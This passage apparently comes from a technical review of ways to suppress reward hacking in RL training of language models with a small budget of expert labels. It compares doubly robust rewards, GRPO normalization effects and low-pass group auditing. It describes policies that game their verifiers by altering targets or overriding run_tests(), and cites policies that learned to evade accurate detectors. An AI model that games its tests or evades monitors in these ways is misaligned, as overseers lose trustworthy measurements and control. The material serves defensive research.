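Earlier studies of the method used at least 50 human labels, and usually more than 200. Eyre and Madras found that with very few human labels, the method could do worse than averaging those labels and ignoring the automatic ones. A slope fitted to a few points varies a lot from sample to sample. Labelling 5 per cent of accepted answers gives about six labels per step. If 70 per cent of accepted answers are correct, an estimate from six labels has a standard deviation of 19 percentage points, so the estimated weight could easily be 0.5 or 0.9.

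Using the same labels to set both the weight and the correction causes a second problem. Eyre and Madras note that this can bias the estimate when there are few labels. In RL the bias favours exploits, as a small example shows. Suppose the judge accepts one correct answer and one exploit, and the expert checks each with probability 0.5. The weight w is the share of checked answers that are correct, or 1 if the expert checks neither.

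| Answers checked | w | Reward of the correct answer | Reward of the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the correct answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the exploit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Average | | 0.875 | 0.375 |

The averages should be 1 and 0. Catching the exploit lowers w, which reduces the penalty just when the exploit should receive it. The correct answer's lead over the exploit shrinks from 1 to 0.5.

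Eyre and Madras stabilize the weight with ridge regression, which adds a positive number to the variance in the denominator and so pulls the weight toward 0. On several research datasets, such as galaxy images and satellite measurements of deforestation, the resulting estimate did at least as well as the plain average of the human labels. Ridge regression doesn't remove the bias, though, because it still uses the current labels to compute the weight.

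An experimenter can remove the bias by calculating w only from the labels of earlier training steps. The weight is then fixed before the current checks, so the original proof applies again. An outdated weight adds noise but no bias. Liu, Neary and colleagues similarly use a moving average over training steps, but theirs includes the current step. With a label budget as small as 5 per cent, keeping w at 1 until the labels clearly show a large exploit share is probably safer than refitting it at every step.

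### Corrections that assume fixed error rates

Another family of methods corrects all of the judge's scores with one formula. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, assume that the judge accepts every wrong answer with the same probability a and rejects every correct answer with the same probability b, where a + b is below 1. They then replace the judge's score J with

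R = (J − a) / (1 − a − b)

In their main simulation, a is 0.1 and b is 0.2. An accepted answer gets a reward of 0.9/0.7 = 1.29, and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.7 = −0.14. A correct answer averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1, and a wrong one averages 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0. So this correction is also unbiased, provided the errors are random.

Exploits break that assumption. An altered target that the judge always accepts earns 1.29 every time, more than a correct answer's average of 1. The formula can't prevent this because it gives every accepted answer the same reward, whether the answer is correct or an exploit.

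The error rates also change during training. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, a judge came to accept almost every wrong answer. As a approaches 1 − b, the denominator approaches 0 and the corrected rewards become very large. If a exceeds 1 − b, the formula reverses the sign of the reward. Keeping the initial value of a avoids this, but that value applies to the initial policy's answers, not the current policy's.

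Cai and colleagues also propose a version that needs only b. It multiplies the gradient of each accepted answer's log-probability by b and that of each rejected answer by b − 1. With b = 0.2, these weights are 0.2 and −0.8, so correct answers average 0 and wrong ones −0.7. The expected update still points in the right direction because only the differences between weights matter. An exploit that always passes has a weight of 0.2, again higher than a correct answer's average.

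They estimate b by sending a random sample of rejected answers to a small language model and dividing the number of rejections it overturns by the sampling rate. This uses the same inverse-propensity idea as the doubly robust reward, but only on rejected answers. Every exploit is an accepted answer, so these checks never find one. Their method treats the rule-based verifier's rate of wrongful acceptance as 0.

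The approach seems to work for random errors. Cai and colleagues trained four models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems and flipped some of the verdicts at random. Both corrections did better than uncorrected training and came close to training on clean rewards. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that errors triggered by an answer's content, such as a stock phrase that leads the judge to a wrong verdict, violate their assumptions.

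### What GRPO's normalization does to the penalty

Many GRPO implementations divide by the group's standard deviation. This puts all prompts on a similar scale, but it also biases the doubly robust correction, because the standard deviation depends on the rewards. A very large penalty therefore increases the number it is divided by.

Suppose one answer in a group of K receives a very large negative reward R, and the other rewards are small by comparison. The group's average is about R/K. The penalized answer lies about (K − 1)|R|/K below this average, and each of the others lies about |R|/K above it. The standard deviation is about |R|/√K. Dividing by it cancels |R|, so the advantages approach

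- −(K − 1)/√K for the penalized answer
- +1/√K for every other answer

With K = 8, the limits are −2.47 and +0.35. Increasing the penalty from 19 to 1,900 barely changes the advantages, and Li and colleagues prove that no normalized advantage can fall below the lower limit. They call this effect *saturation*.

The positive advantages also go to the wrong answers. Suppose a group contains four exploits and four failures, and the expert catches one exploit at p = 0.05. The rewards are −19 for the caught exploit, 1 for each of the other exploits and 0 for each failure. After normalization, the advantages are −2.47 for the caught exploit, +0.44 for each uncaught exploit and +0.29 for each failure. Catching one exploit therefore reinforces the other three, and more strongly than it reinforces the failures.

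The training signal for correct answers also gets weaker. In a group with one correct answer, one exploit and six failures, a full check gives the correct answer an advantage of +2.47 and everything else −0.35. If the expert instead catches the exploit during a 5 per cent check, the exploit's reward of −19 accounts for most of the standard deviation. The correct answer's advantage drops to +0.48 and each failure's rises to +0.33, leaving almost no difference between a correct answer and a failure in this update.

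Li and colleagues calculated the average effect for a Countdown-Code group with four exploits and four failures, where the expert checks each accepted answer with probability 0.28. The judge in that environment gives 1.2 for a pass and 0.2 for a well-formed failure. To make exploits average −0.8, which is below the reward for failure, they replaced G with −0.8 in the doubly robust formula. A caught exploit therefore receives 1.2 − 2/0.28 = −5.94. They measured the push on exploits as the sum of the exploits' advantages divided by the group size. A positive number means the update reinforces exploits overall.

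The push is +0.468 without any checks and −0.468 with a full check. With the 28 per cent check, it averages +0.016. The correction was meant to reverse the reinforcement, but it only cancels nearly all of it. The push varies with the number of exploits caught.

| Exploits caught | Probability | Push on exploits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 per cent | +0.468 |
| 1 | 42 per cent | −0.083 |
| 2 | 24 per cent | −0.212 |
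| 3 | 6 per cent | −0.330 |
| 4 | 1 per cent | −0.468 |

Catching one exploit produces a push of only −0.083, because the uncaught exploits' positive advantages offset most of the caught one's penalty. The push should be strongly negative, to make up for the groups in which the expert catches none. Without the division by the standard deviation, the partial check and the full check both give an average push of −0.25.

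Smaller budgets make the problem worse. With the simpler rewards of 1 and 0, a 5 per cent check leaves a group of four exploits and four failures with an average push of +0.35. The push would be +0.47 without checks and 0 with a full check, so normalization removes about three quarters of the correction. A harsher penalty can't make up the difference. Li and colleagues prove that the average push on this group stays above +0.29 whatever reward a caught exploit receives, because the expert finds no exploit in 81 per cent of such groups and a catch in the rest has a limited effect.

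The correction can still work despite normalization. In a group of two answers, one an exploit and the other a failure, the exploit's advantage is +0.71 if unchecked and −0.71 if caught, provided that a caught exploit earns less than a failure. Its average advantage is therefore negative if the expert checks more than half of accepted answers, but few developers who need sparse labels could afford that many.

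The easiest fix is to skip the division and use the reward minus the group's average as the advantage. This restores the unbiased average, but also the full size of the penalty. In the group with one caught exploit at p = 0.05, the caught exploit has an advantage of −17, compared with +3 for each uncaught exploit and +2 for each failure. Gradient clipping is then likely to shrink the update. Even so, in single runs on Countdown-Code, Li and colleagues saw far less exploitation without the division than with it.

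### Correcting the advantages of whole groups

In the blog post *Audit the group, not the patch* (2026), Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman proposed a repair that keeps the normalization. They studied coding agents, whose program changes (patches) a developer can test quickly with a few tests or more slowly with the full suite. They compared ways to estimate the full suite's training signal from a sample, on a fixed collection of attempts and without any training. One of their methods corrects the advantages instead of the rewards.

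Li and colleagues describe the method as follows. The experimenter chooses each group with probability s and checks every accepted answer in the chosen groups. For each answer, let A be its normalized advantage under the judge's rewards and F its normalized advantage after a full check of the group. The corrected advantage is

A + (z/s)(F − A)

where z is 1 if the experimenter checked the group and 0 otherwise. This is the doubly robust formula again, with advantages in place of scores. Since z/s averages 1, the corrected advantage averages F.

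GRPO normalizes the judge's rewards and the fully checked rewards separately before the division by s, so the standard deviation can't cancel that division. For the same reason, the training software must not normalize the corrected advantages again, and Li and colleagues switched this step off. Subtracting the group's average again changes nothing, because the corrected advantages already add up to 0 within each group.

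In the Countdown-Code group with four exploits and four failures, each exploit has an advantage of +0.94 under the judge's rewards and −0.94 after a full check. With s = 0.28, the method gives the following results.

| Group | Probability | Advantage of each exploit | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked | 72 per cent | +0.94 | −0.94 |
| Checked | 28 per cent | −5.75 | +5.75 |
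| Average | | −0.94 | +0.94 |

The average push on exploits is −0.468, exactly the same as with full checking. The expert reads either all four exploits in a group or none of them, so penalizing one exploit never raises the push on an uncaught one in the same group.

Checking whole groups uses the same expected number of labels as checking answers individually at the same rate. This group has four accepted answers, so it uses 0.28 × 4 = 1.12 labels on average either way. But the labels come in larger clusters. In a step with 32 groups, a 5 per cent rate means the expert checks one or two whole groups and sees none of the other 30 or so.

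The method removes the bias that normalization causes, but not the noise. The variance of the corrected advantage is

((1 − s)/s) × (F − A)²

which is the earlier variance formula with advantages in place of scores. For an exploit in the Countdown-Code group it comes to 9, a standard deviation of 3 around an average of −0.94. In 72 per cent of such groups the update still reinforces every exploit at full strength, and training depends on large corrections in the remaining 28 per cent to reverse this. In Li and colleagues' Countdown-Code runs the method did bring exploitation down, but the policies ended up less accurate than with a full check, which has the same average update and no sampling noise.

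## Choosing which outputs to check and how to penalize a caught exploit

The doubly robust reward and the group-level correction are right on average but noisy. Li and colleagues tested an alternative that accepts some bias for steadier updates. It gives each caught exploit a fixed penalty, regardless of the checking rate, and checks the groups where an uncaught exploit would gain the most. They varied which answers were checked separately from the size of the penalty, which makes this the most direct test so far of whether a limited number of gold labels can stop exploitation.

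### The two environments

The first environment, from *Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025), is the LeetCode environment described earlier, in which the policy can replace the function that tests its program. The prompt only briefly mentions this function's name, run_tests(). Before RL, Qwen3-4B exploited this loophole or tried to in 0.09 per cent of its answers. It discovered the loophole after 80 to 100 steps of RL, and after 200 steps it exploited it in 79 per cent of its answers to separate test problems.

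The second environment is Countdown-Code, where the usual exploit is still to change the target. In each environment, Li and colleagues trained a policy without checks until about a quarter of its answers were exploits. They started every comparison run from that checkpoint and trained for 40 more steps.

| | LeetCode | Countdown-Code |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Qwen3-4B, training only a small set of added weights | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, training all weights |
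| Answers per step | 16 prompts × 16 answers | 32 prompts × 8 answers |
| Reward for an accepted answer | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| Reward for an honest failure | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Exploit rate at the start | 24.2 per cent | 25.4 per cent |
| Usual label budget, as a share of accepted answers | 33 per cent | 28 per cent |

An honest failure here is a properly formatted answer that the judge rejects. Each run took about two hours on one GPU. The main comparisons used three seeds, but many others used only one. The late exploit rate is the exploit rate averaged over the last ten steps.

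### How often random checks have to catch an exploit

Wong and colleagues describe a run in which the penalty was too small. They simulated an exploit detector with 90 per cent accuracy. A detected exploit earned 0.5, the same as an honest failure, and an undetected one earned 3.5. An exploit therefore earned 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 on average, more than an honest failure, and the policy learned to exploit the judge. They calculated that a reward of −0.5 for detected exploits would have reduced the average to −0.1.

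The same arithmetic gives a threshold for any penalty. Suppose an exploit earns a if it goes unchecked and c if a check catches it, while an honest failure earns b. If the expert checks each accepted answer with probability p, an exploit earns (1 − p)a + pc on average. This is less than b only if

p > (a − b) / (a − c)

In LeetCode, where a = 3.5 and b = 0.5, the threshold depends on the penalty as follows.

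| Reward for a caught exploit (c) | Share of accepted answers the expert must check |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | No share is enough |
| −0.25 | More than 80 per cent |
| −2.5 | More than 50 per cent |
| −11.5 | More than 20 per cent |

Li and colleagues mostly used a penalty of −2.5 in LeetCode and −0.8 in Countdown-Code. Both follow the formula c = 2b − a, which they call the *reflected penalty* because c is as far below the reward for failure as the reward for a pass is above it. This makes a − c twice a − b, so the threshold is always one half. Random checks on 33 or 28 per cent of accepted answers fall below that threshold and should therefore fail. A LeetCode exploit would still earn about 1.5 on average, three times as much as an honest failure.

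This threshold is a simplification, and it does not appear in Li and colleagues' paper. It compares an exploit only with an honest failure, whereas GRPO compares it with the group's average. If training subtracts the average without dividing by the standard deviation, the condition becomes

p > (a − m) / (a − c)

where m is the average reward of the answers in the group that are not exploits. If half of those answers are correct and half are failures, m is 2 in LeetCode, and with the reflected penalty the threshold falls to 25 per cent.

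Khalifa and colleagues caught every exploit by a seven-billion-parameter policy, but only reduced the reward for each from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. An honest failure received 0, so exploits always scored higher than honest failures. All three penalties still brought the exploit rate below 20 per cent, with larger penalties lowering it further, and the policy kept improving at the real task. An honest solution received 1, so once a group contained enough of them, the exploits scored below the group's average. The threshold of one half is therefore most relevant to problems the policy can't solve honestly.

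Random checks failed to stop the exploit in the LeetCode runs. With the reflected penalty and checks on a random 33 per cent of accepted answers, the late exploit rate was 45.6, 49.9 and 55.8 per cent in the three seeds, compared with 53.4 per cent in a run with no checks.

### Reversing the push on a whole group

Checking every accepted answer in a group has a simpler effect than checking only some of them. The table shows the advantages, before division by the standard deviation, for a LeetCode group with four exploits and twelve honest failures.

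| Reward for the four exploits | Advantage of each exploit | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (no check) | +2.25 | −0.75 |
| 0.5 (caught, same as failure) | 0 | 0 |
| −2.5 (caught, reflected penalty) | −2.25 | +0.75 |

If caught exploits earn the same reward as failures, all sixteen rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from the group. The reflected penalty flips the sign of every advantage but keeps its size, so the update pushes the policy away from exploits as strongly as it would otherwise have pushed toward them.

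If training also divides by the standard deviation, any reward below 0.5 has practically the same effect, because the division cancels the size of the penalty. This changes the threshold when the expert checks whole groups at random. An unchecked group of exploits and failures pushes the policy toward exploits, and a checked one pushes it away by the same amount, however harsh the penalty is, so the expert has to check more than half of such groups.

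Li and colleagues compared checking whole groups with checking single answers, using a penalty of −11.5 and random checks on 40 per cent of accepted answers, twice what the simple threshold requires. Checking whole groups failed to suppress exploitation in both seeds. Checking single answers suppressed it in one seed, while the other ended with a late exploit rate of 13.7 per cent. Because of saturation, a single exploit caught at −11.5 also shrinks the positive advantages of uncaught exploits in the same group. When whole groups are checked at random, exploits in the unchecked groups keep their full advantages. With a penalty of 0, just below the reward for failure, checking whole groups worked slightly better than checking single answers.

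### Checking the groups with the fewest accepted answers

An exploit gains the most when few other answers in its group pass, as on the hard mathematics problems of Lyu and colleagues. The same formula, adapted to LeetCode's groups of 16, gives these normalized advantages when all the rejected answers are honest failures:

| Accepted answers in the group | Advantage of each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 |
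| 4 | 1.68 |
| 8 | 0.97 |
| 12 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0 |

Suppose all the accepted answers in a group are exploits, and a full check reverses their advantages. One label on a lone exploit then changes the update almost seven times as much as one label in a group with twelve exploits. Groups with few accepted answers also tend to come from hard problems, where an accepted answer is more likely to be an exploit.

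Li and colleagues therefore sort the groups by their number of accepted answers and check whole groups, starting with the fewest, until the budget runs out. They call this low-pass budgeted auditing (*low-pass rule* for short). Suppose six groups have 1, 3, 5, 8, 13 and 15 accepted answers, 45 in all, and the budget is 15 labels. The expert checks the first three groups, which takes 9 labels. The fourth group needs 8 labels but only 6 remain, so the expert checks it with probability 6/8, which makes the expected total exactly 15 labels. The rule uses only the judge's verdicts, whereas rules that select uncertain outputs need a confidence score, which a test suite does not provide.

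Li and colleagues prove that the low-pass rule minimizes the total push on exploits among all rules that check whole groups, choose them only by the number of accepted answers and apply a fixed penalty. The proof assumes that a label is worth no more in a group with more accepted answers. They then tested whether the rule was optimal on 72 sets of answers from the two environments, scoring each set by two objectives. It was optimal in 123 of the 144 cases and very close to optimal in the others.

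In LeetCode, the rule for choosing which outputs to check determined whether a run succeeded or failed. All the runs with checks in this table used the reflected penalty and a budget of 33 per cent of accepted answers.

| Answers checked | Late exploit rate, by seed (%) | Gold labels per run |
|---|---|---|
| None (one seed) | 53.4 | 0 |
| Random single answers | 45.6, 49.9, 55.8 | About 2,650 |
| Random whole groups | 36.3, 51.7, 45.0 | 2,451 to 2,714 |
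| Groups with the fewest accepted answers | 0.1, 0.0, 0.2 | 1,314 to 1,385 |

With the low-pass rule, exploits almost disappeared within about ten steps, which roughly halved the number of labels. In the first five steps, 55 to 63 per cent of the labels revealed an exploit, compared with 44 to 46 per cent when the groups were chosen at random.

The difference carried over to new test problems, where 49 to 62 per cent of answers were exploits after training with random group checks, but at most 0.3 per cent were after training with the low-pass rule. Most answers still defined a test function with random group checks, whereas at most 0.4 per cent of answers late in training did with the low-pass rule.

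On another set of held-out problems, policies trained with random group checks tried the exploit almost regardless of difficulty, in 98.6 per cent of answers to the easiest third and 94.0 per cent of answers to the hardest third. But only 1.9 per cent of answers to the easiest third counted as exploits, compared with 31.8 per cent for the hardest third, because most programs for easy problems would have passed the real tests anyway. Testing only on easy problems would therefore have missed most of the exploits.

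In Countdown-Code, Li and colleagues compared the low-pass rule with random group checks on one seed. The late exploit rate was 0.08 per cent with the low-pass rule and 50.1 per cent with random checks. The policy trained with the low-pass rule also scored 5.3 percentage points higher on the test problems, so suppressing exploits helped it learn the real task. The LeetCode runs had not shown this benefit.

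### Why a caught exploit should earn less than a failure

Choosing the right groups to check was not enough. In single LeetCode runs, Li and colleagues checked eight groups at every step and varied the reward for a caught exploit.

| Groups checked per step | Reward for a caught exploit | Late exploit rate (%) | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 at random | 0.5 | 42.5 | 4,069 |
| 8 with the fewest accepted answers | 0.5 | 46.4 | 3,348 |
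| 8 with the fewest accepted answers | −2.5 | 0.04 | 1,779 |
| All | 0.5 | 3.1 | 5,161 |

When caught exploits received the same reward as failures, checking the groups with the fewest accepted answers worked no better than checking random groups. A group containing only caught exploits and failures contributed nothing to the update, while the unchecked groups kept reinforcing exploits. Exploits also spread to groups the checks did not reach, as the share in groups with at least 12 accepted answers out of 16 rose from about half to more than 80 per cent. By then, the eight groups with the fewest accepted answers contained no more exploits than eight random ones.

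Even a full check did not work reliably with this mild penalty. The late exploit rate ranged from 1.4 to 21.1 per cent across the three seeds mentioned earlier. With the reflected penalty, a full check left no exploits in any of the three seeds. The mild penalty was probably unreliable partly because a correct program with its own test function still earns the full reward, so the policy keeps writing such functions. In the worst of the three seeds with the mild penalty, 43 per cent of late answers still defined one. With the reflected penalty, at most 0.12 per cent did.

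Wong and colleagues got better results from the mild penalty. When they caught every exploit and gave it 0.5, the final exploit rate was about 0 per cent. They applied the penalty from the beginning of RL, before the policy discovered the loophole, whereas Li and colleagues had to remove an exploit that was already common. A mild penalty may be enough to prevent exploitation but not to remove it, although the two studies also used different learning rates. Wong and colleagues also tried leaving caught exploits out of the update. This was slightly less effective, as the exploit rate rose slowly during training and ended at 0.9 per cent.

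The penalty can be small if the expert checks whole groups and training divides by the standard deviation. In one LeetCode run, the low-pass rule also suppressed exploitation with a reward of −0.25 for caught exploits. A developer whose experts sometimes reject correct answers might prefer a small penalty, since Wong and colleagues warn that a large one does more harm when wrongly applied to an answer. But a small penalty may not protect those answers much, because dividing by the standard deviation can give it most of the effect of a large one.

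### Smaller budgets

Li and colleagues also lowered the budget in LeetCode. The rows with two exploit rates come from two seeds, and the others from one.

| Share of accepted answers checked | Method | Late exploit rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | Low-pass rule | 0.12, 0.27 |
| 10 per cent | Low-pass rule | 40.2, 45.0 |
| 10 per cent | Low-pass rule, penalty of −11.5 | 7.9 |
| 10 per cent | Low-pass rule, corrections multiplied by 3.1 | 0.04 |
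| 10 per cent | Group-level advantage correction | 0.82 |

With only 10 per cent of groups checked, the corrections were too few to outweigh the reinforcement of exploits in the unchecked groups. A harsher penalty helped temporarily, but exploits were rising again by the end of that run. Multiplying the corrections worked much better. As in the group-level correction, Li and colleagues applied the multiplier, here 3.1, to the change in each checked group's advantages, so that dividing by the standard deviation could not cancel it.

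The run with multiplied corrections used 456 gold labels, about 4.5 per cent of its 10,240 answers. The ordinary low-pass rule used 801 labels at the same 10 per cent budget and failed, because the exploits kept the number of accepted answers high. The group-level correction, which multiplies the difference by 1/0.1 = 10 in randomly chosen groups, used 540 labels. The multiplied and group-level corrections both succeeded and came closest to checking only one answer in twenty, but each result comes from a single run.

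Calculating the factor of 3.1 also required knowing which answers in a separate set were exploits, which a developer would not know. The factor is the ratio between the effect of a full check and the effect of the low-pass rule on that set, which contains answers to about 1,000 prompts. The group-level correction needs only the checking probability, so it is easier to use with a real expert.

The budget also has to be larger if the checks start late. A budget of 20 per cent was enough when checks began after 80 steps of training without them. In a single pilot where they began after 120 steps, the low-pass rule with the same budget left a late exploit rate of 31 per cent.

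### What noise costs

The doubly robust reward and the group-level correction of Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman both suppressed exploitation in Countdown-Code. To compare them with the low-pass rule, Li and colleagues gave all three methods the same target for caught exploits (−0.8) and the same 28 per cent budget. They trained with the doubly robust reward without dividing by the standard deviation, to keep it unbiased. They tested every final policy on 1,000 new problems, with eight answers to each. In seeds 2 and 3, the low-pass policies answered about 52 per cent correctly.

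| Training | Late exploit rate (%) | Test accuracy compared with the low-pass rule, by seed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Doubly robust reward | Below 1 | −6.1, −11.8, −7.3 |
| Group-level correction | 0.35 to 2.19 | −8.0, −11.5, −10.0 |
| Full check | Below 2 | +2.1, 0.0, −2.2 |

On any given batch, the full check has the same average update as the two corrections but no sampling noise, and it matched the low-pass rule to within about two points. The two corrections therefore lost accuracy because of sampling noise rather than their average update. They estimated that update from a random sample of checks, multiplying each observed correction by 1/0.28, or about 3.6.

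The low-pass rule applies no multiplier and chooses groups almost entirely by their number of accepted answers. Chance only breaks ties and decides whether the expert checks the last group. The rule's update is biased because it ignores exploits in groups with many accepted answers, but those exploits gain little from each update, so the bias did little harm here. The rule matched the full check with 28 per cent of the labels.

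Another run supports this explanation. Li and colleagues checked groups with few accepted answers more often, and kept the group-level correction unbiased by dividing each correction by the group's probability of being checked. Test accuracy was 6.8 points higher than with uniform checking and 1.2 points lower than with the low-pass rule, a difference small enough to be chance. The run used a single seed, and the checking probabilities came from the separate sample of gold labels mentioned earlier.

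Longer answers do not explain the losses. The policies trained with the doubly robust reward left 3.3 to 13.9 per cent of their test answers unfinished at the 2,048-token limit, compared with 0.2 to 1.6 per cent for the low-pass policies. When Li and colleagues let the policies continue the unfinished answers to 4,096 tokens, only 9 of 1,779 were correct.

They did not identify which part of the randomness does the damage. Gradient clipping could contribute, but it cannot have cancelled the corrections, since exploitation fell under both methods. The result also comes from only three seeds per method in one environment. In LeetCode, test accuracy after training did not detectably differ between the group-level correction and the low-pass rule, but this is weak evidence because test accuracy there barely reflects exploitation.

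When Li and colleagues trained with the doubly robust reward and divided by the standard deviation, the late exploit rate was 19.1 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent without the division. This agrees with *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025), which concludes that under GRPO a correction for randomly flipped rewards must also account for the effect of noise on the standard deviation. The late exploit rate was also high, at 14.7 per cent, when the doubly robust reward used the reward for failure as its target for caught exploits. These were single runs.

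The low-pass rule works with or without the division. Without the division, accuracy late in training in Countdown-Code was 4.5 to 11.1 points higher, but the answers were longer. In one seed, 18.7 per cent of test answers were unreadable, almost all because they reached the length limit.

### Labelled groups only, ideal selection and the projected correction

Three more single runs in Countdown-Code test other parts of the design. Each uses either the reflected penalty or a correction in its place. The low-pass rule is included for comparison.

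| Training | Late exploit rate (%) | Late correct answers (%) | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-pass rule | 0.08 | 43.2 | 1,403 |
| Checked groups only | 0.04 | 43.9 | 1,322 |
| Selection with full knowledge | 0.00 | 45.3 | 648 |
| Projected correction | 64.8 | 18.1 | 2,006 |

In the labelled-only run, Li and colleagues chose groups by the low-pass rule and left the unchecked groups out of the update. During training, the policy did as well on exploits and correct answers as it did when those groups were included, so the judge's scores on them added little to either. But its late answers averaged 1,148 tokens, compared with 749 when the unchecked groups were included, and 34.4 per cent of its test answers contained no solution, almost always because they ran out of space. The unchecked groups seem to have kept the answers short. They have the most accepted answers, so they probably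 contain many easy problems with short solutions.

For the second run, Li and colleagues used all the hidden gold labels to decide which groups to check. They ranked the groups by the corrective advantage gap, the difference between the advantages under the judge's scores and under the true scores. Wang and colleagues introduced this measure for CARE, their method for choosing which mathematics problems need a true answer. The run matched the low-pass rule with fewer than half the labels, mainly because it skipped groups where checking would change nothing, such as those where every accepted answer is correct. No developer could select groups this way, since it requires the labels in advance, but the result does show that a rule that better predicts where the exploits are could save many labels.

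The projected correction failed badly, although in a small experiment by Moya and colleagues it had worked almost as well with a quarter of the usual checks as with all of them. When Li and colleagues trained all of the policy's weights, the original version made the policy collapse within one step, so they adapted the projection to the AdamW optimizer. The original guarantees no longer apply to this adapted version. The method also keeps the judge's rewards unchanged, so every step still reinforces exploits and the correction has to counteract this separately. Without the projection, the late exploit rate was 15.2 per cent, and 26.5 per cent of late answers were correct. The failure may therefore come from the adaptation or the chosen size of the correction rather than from the original idea.

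### Predicting which runs will succeed

Li and colleagues also tried to predict a run's outcome from its starting checkpoint. They sampled answers to about 1,000 prompts and calculated the average push on exploits under the chosen rule and penalty. They predicted a late exploit rate below 2 per cent if the push was negative and at least 10 per cent if it was positive. The predictions were right for 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 runs for which they had recorded predictions in advance.

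All three misses among the 16 ended between the two limits. Two runs with the group-level correction were predicted to fall below 2 per cent but ended at 2.2 and 3.4 per cent. The low-pass run with a 10 per cent budget and a penalty of −11.5 was predicted to stay above 10 per cent but ended at 7.9 per cent. Li and colleagues then continued this run and predicted from its new checkpoint that the rate would stay below 10 per cent, but it rose to 40.5 per cent. The 39 do not include this error. The other three misses were among the four runs that compared whole groups with single answers at a penalty of −11.5.

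The record is less impressive than it looks, because many of the runs were easy to predict. The simple threshold of one half correctly predicts 14 of them without sampling any answers. The eight with no checks or with random checks at the usual budgets failed, and the six with a full check succeeded. Several others repeat the same design with a new seed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their predictions with a simple baseline. The runs where the threshold gives no prediction are more informative. Under the low-pass rule, for example, the sign of the push correctly predicted failure at 10 per cent and success at 20 per cent, in two seeds each.

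The size of the push was a poor predictor of the exploit rate. Li and colleagues designed a rule that could check only part of a group and adjusted its choices during training to make the push as negative as possible. In the pilot from step 120, this rule produced a more negative push than the low-pass rule, but its late exploit rate was 48 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for the low-pass rule. The push adds up the advantages of exploits but does not account for how the updates for different answers interact in the policy's weights. Checking only part of a group also leaves to chance which of several similar exploits is penalized, a source of noise that checking the whole group avoids. When Li and colleagues shuffled the advantages among the exploits in a group, the effect on the exploit rate varied by about as much as the average effect of the whole update, or more.

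The prediction also requires many gold labels. One Countdown-Code sample of 1,000 groups needed 5,250 labels, nearly four times as many as a full training run with the low-pass rule. An experimenter with an exact verifier can get that many, but a developer who pays experts for labels would do better to use them for training.

All of these runs lasted 40 steps, used policies with three or four billion parameters, and started after exploitation had become common. Li and colleagues did not test whether exploits return in longer training or whether the same budgets work for larger models. They could choose any budget and trust every label because their gold standards cost almost nothing to run and made no errors that the policy could learn to exploit. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), policies in the same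 LeetCode environment learned to evade even highly accurate detectors by exploiting their systematic flaws.

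## Spending gold labels on repairing the judge

The methods described so far use a gold label to correct the reward or the update for the answers that the expert checked. The judge stays the same, so it is just as likely to accept the next altered target. A developer can instead use the labels to repair the judge, so that one label changes the scores of all similar answers.

### What a repaired judge gains and loses

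Suppose a quarter of the 256 answers in a training step are exploits and the expert checks a random 5 per cent of the answers. The checks catch about three of the 64 exploits. The doubly robust reward penalizes those three and multiplies each correction by 20 to make up for the 61 unchecked exploits. A judge retrained on the same three labels may learn that an altered target is always wrong. If it does, it lowers the scores of all 64 exploits, and of later ones that nobody checks, without the noise the multiplier causes.

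But the judge could fit three labels with many different rules. If the three caught exploits happen to be short, it may learn to mark down short answers, including ones that aren't exploits. Or it may learn only that a target of 175 is wrong and continue to accept other altered targets. Random sampling makes the doubly robust reward correct on average, but it doesn't guarantee this for a retrained judge.

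A developer could also combine the two approaches. Let g be a learned correction to the judge's score J. Starting from the repaired score J + g, the doubly robust reward becomes

R = J + g + (m/p)(G − J − g)

This still averages to the gold label G, provided that g was fitted to labels from earlier steps. The variance for a given output is now ((1 − p)/p)(G − J − g)². At p = 0.05, the variance for an exploit falls from 19 to 0.76 if g lowers its score from 1 to 0.2. If g wrongly lowers a correct answer's score from 1 to 0.8, its variance rises from 0 to 0.76. These variances are calculated from the formula, not measured in an experiment. The retraining experiments below use the repaired judge alone.

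### Several rounds of fresh labels

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, extended the 2022 design to four rounds of retraining. Their gold standard was a reward model with 7 billion parameters, while the policy had 410 million and the judge had 70 million, or 160 million in some runs. In each round, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold standard marked the better one. They then trained a new judge and optimized a policy against it for 6,000 steps. They ran most set-ups with eight seeds.

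In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. When each round restarted from the original policy, the fourth-round gold scores stayed positive even at high KL divergence. The gap between the judge's scores and the gold scores narrowed each round, but most set-ups gained little after the third, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

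Under Gao and colleagues' formula for retraining in k rounds, β · d · log k, the second round adds 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd, so gains should shrink in much this way. The match is only loose because the formula assumes a constant β, but the new labels were improving the judge.

Training the judge on labels from all rounds worked best. Part of this judge's advantage may come from quantity, since it had 4,000 comparisons by the fourth round, up from 1,000 in the first. But a judge trained on only the newest 1,000 comparisons also avoided the first round's collapse, so fresh labels helped even when their number stayed the same. A run with 4,000 comparisons collected from the starting policy before RL would show how much timing matters when the total is equal.

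Combining the judges from different rounds worked less well than pooling their labels. With the small judges, averaging their scores or weights did no better than using the newest judge. With the larger judges, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score worked nearly as well as pooling the labels.

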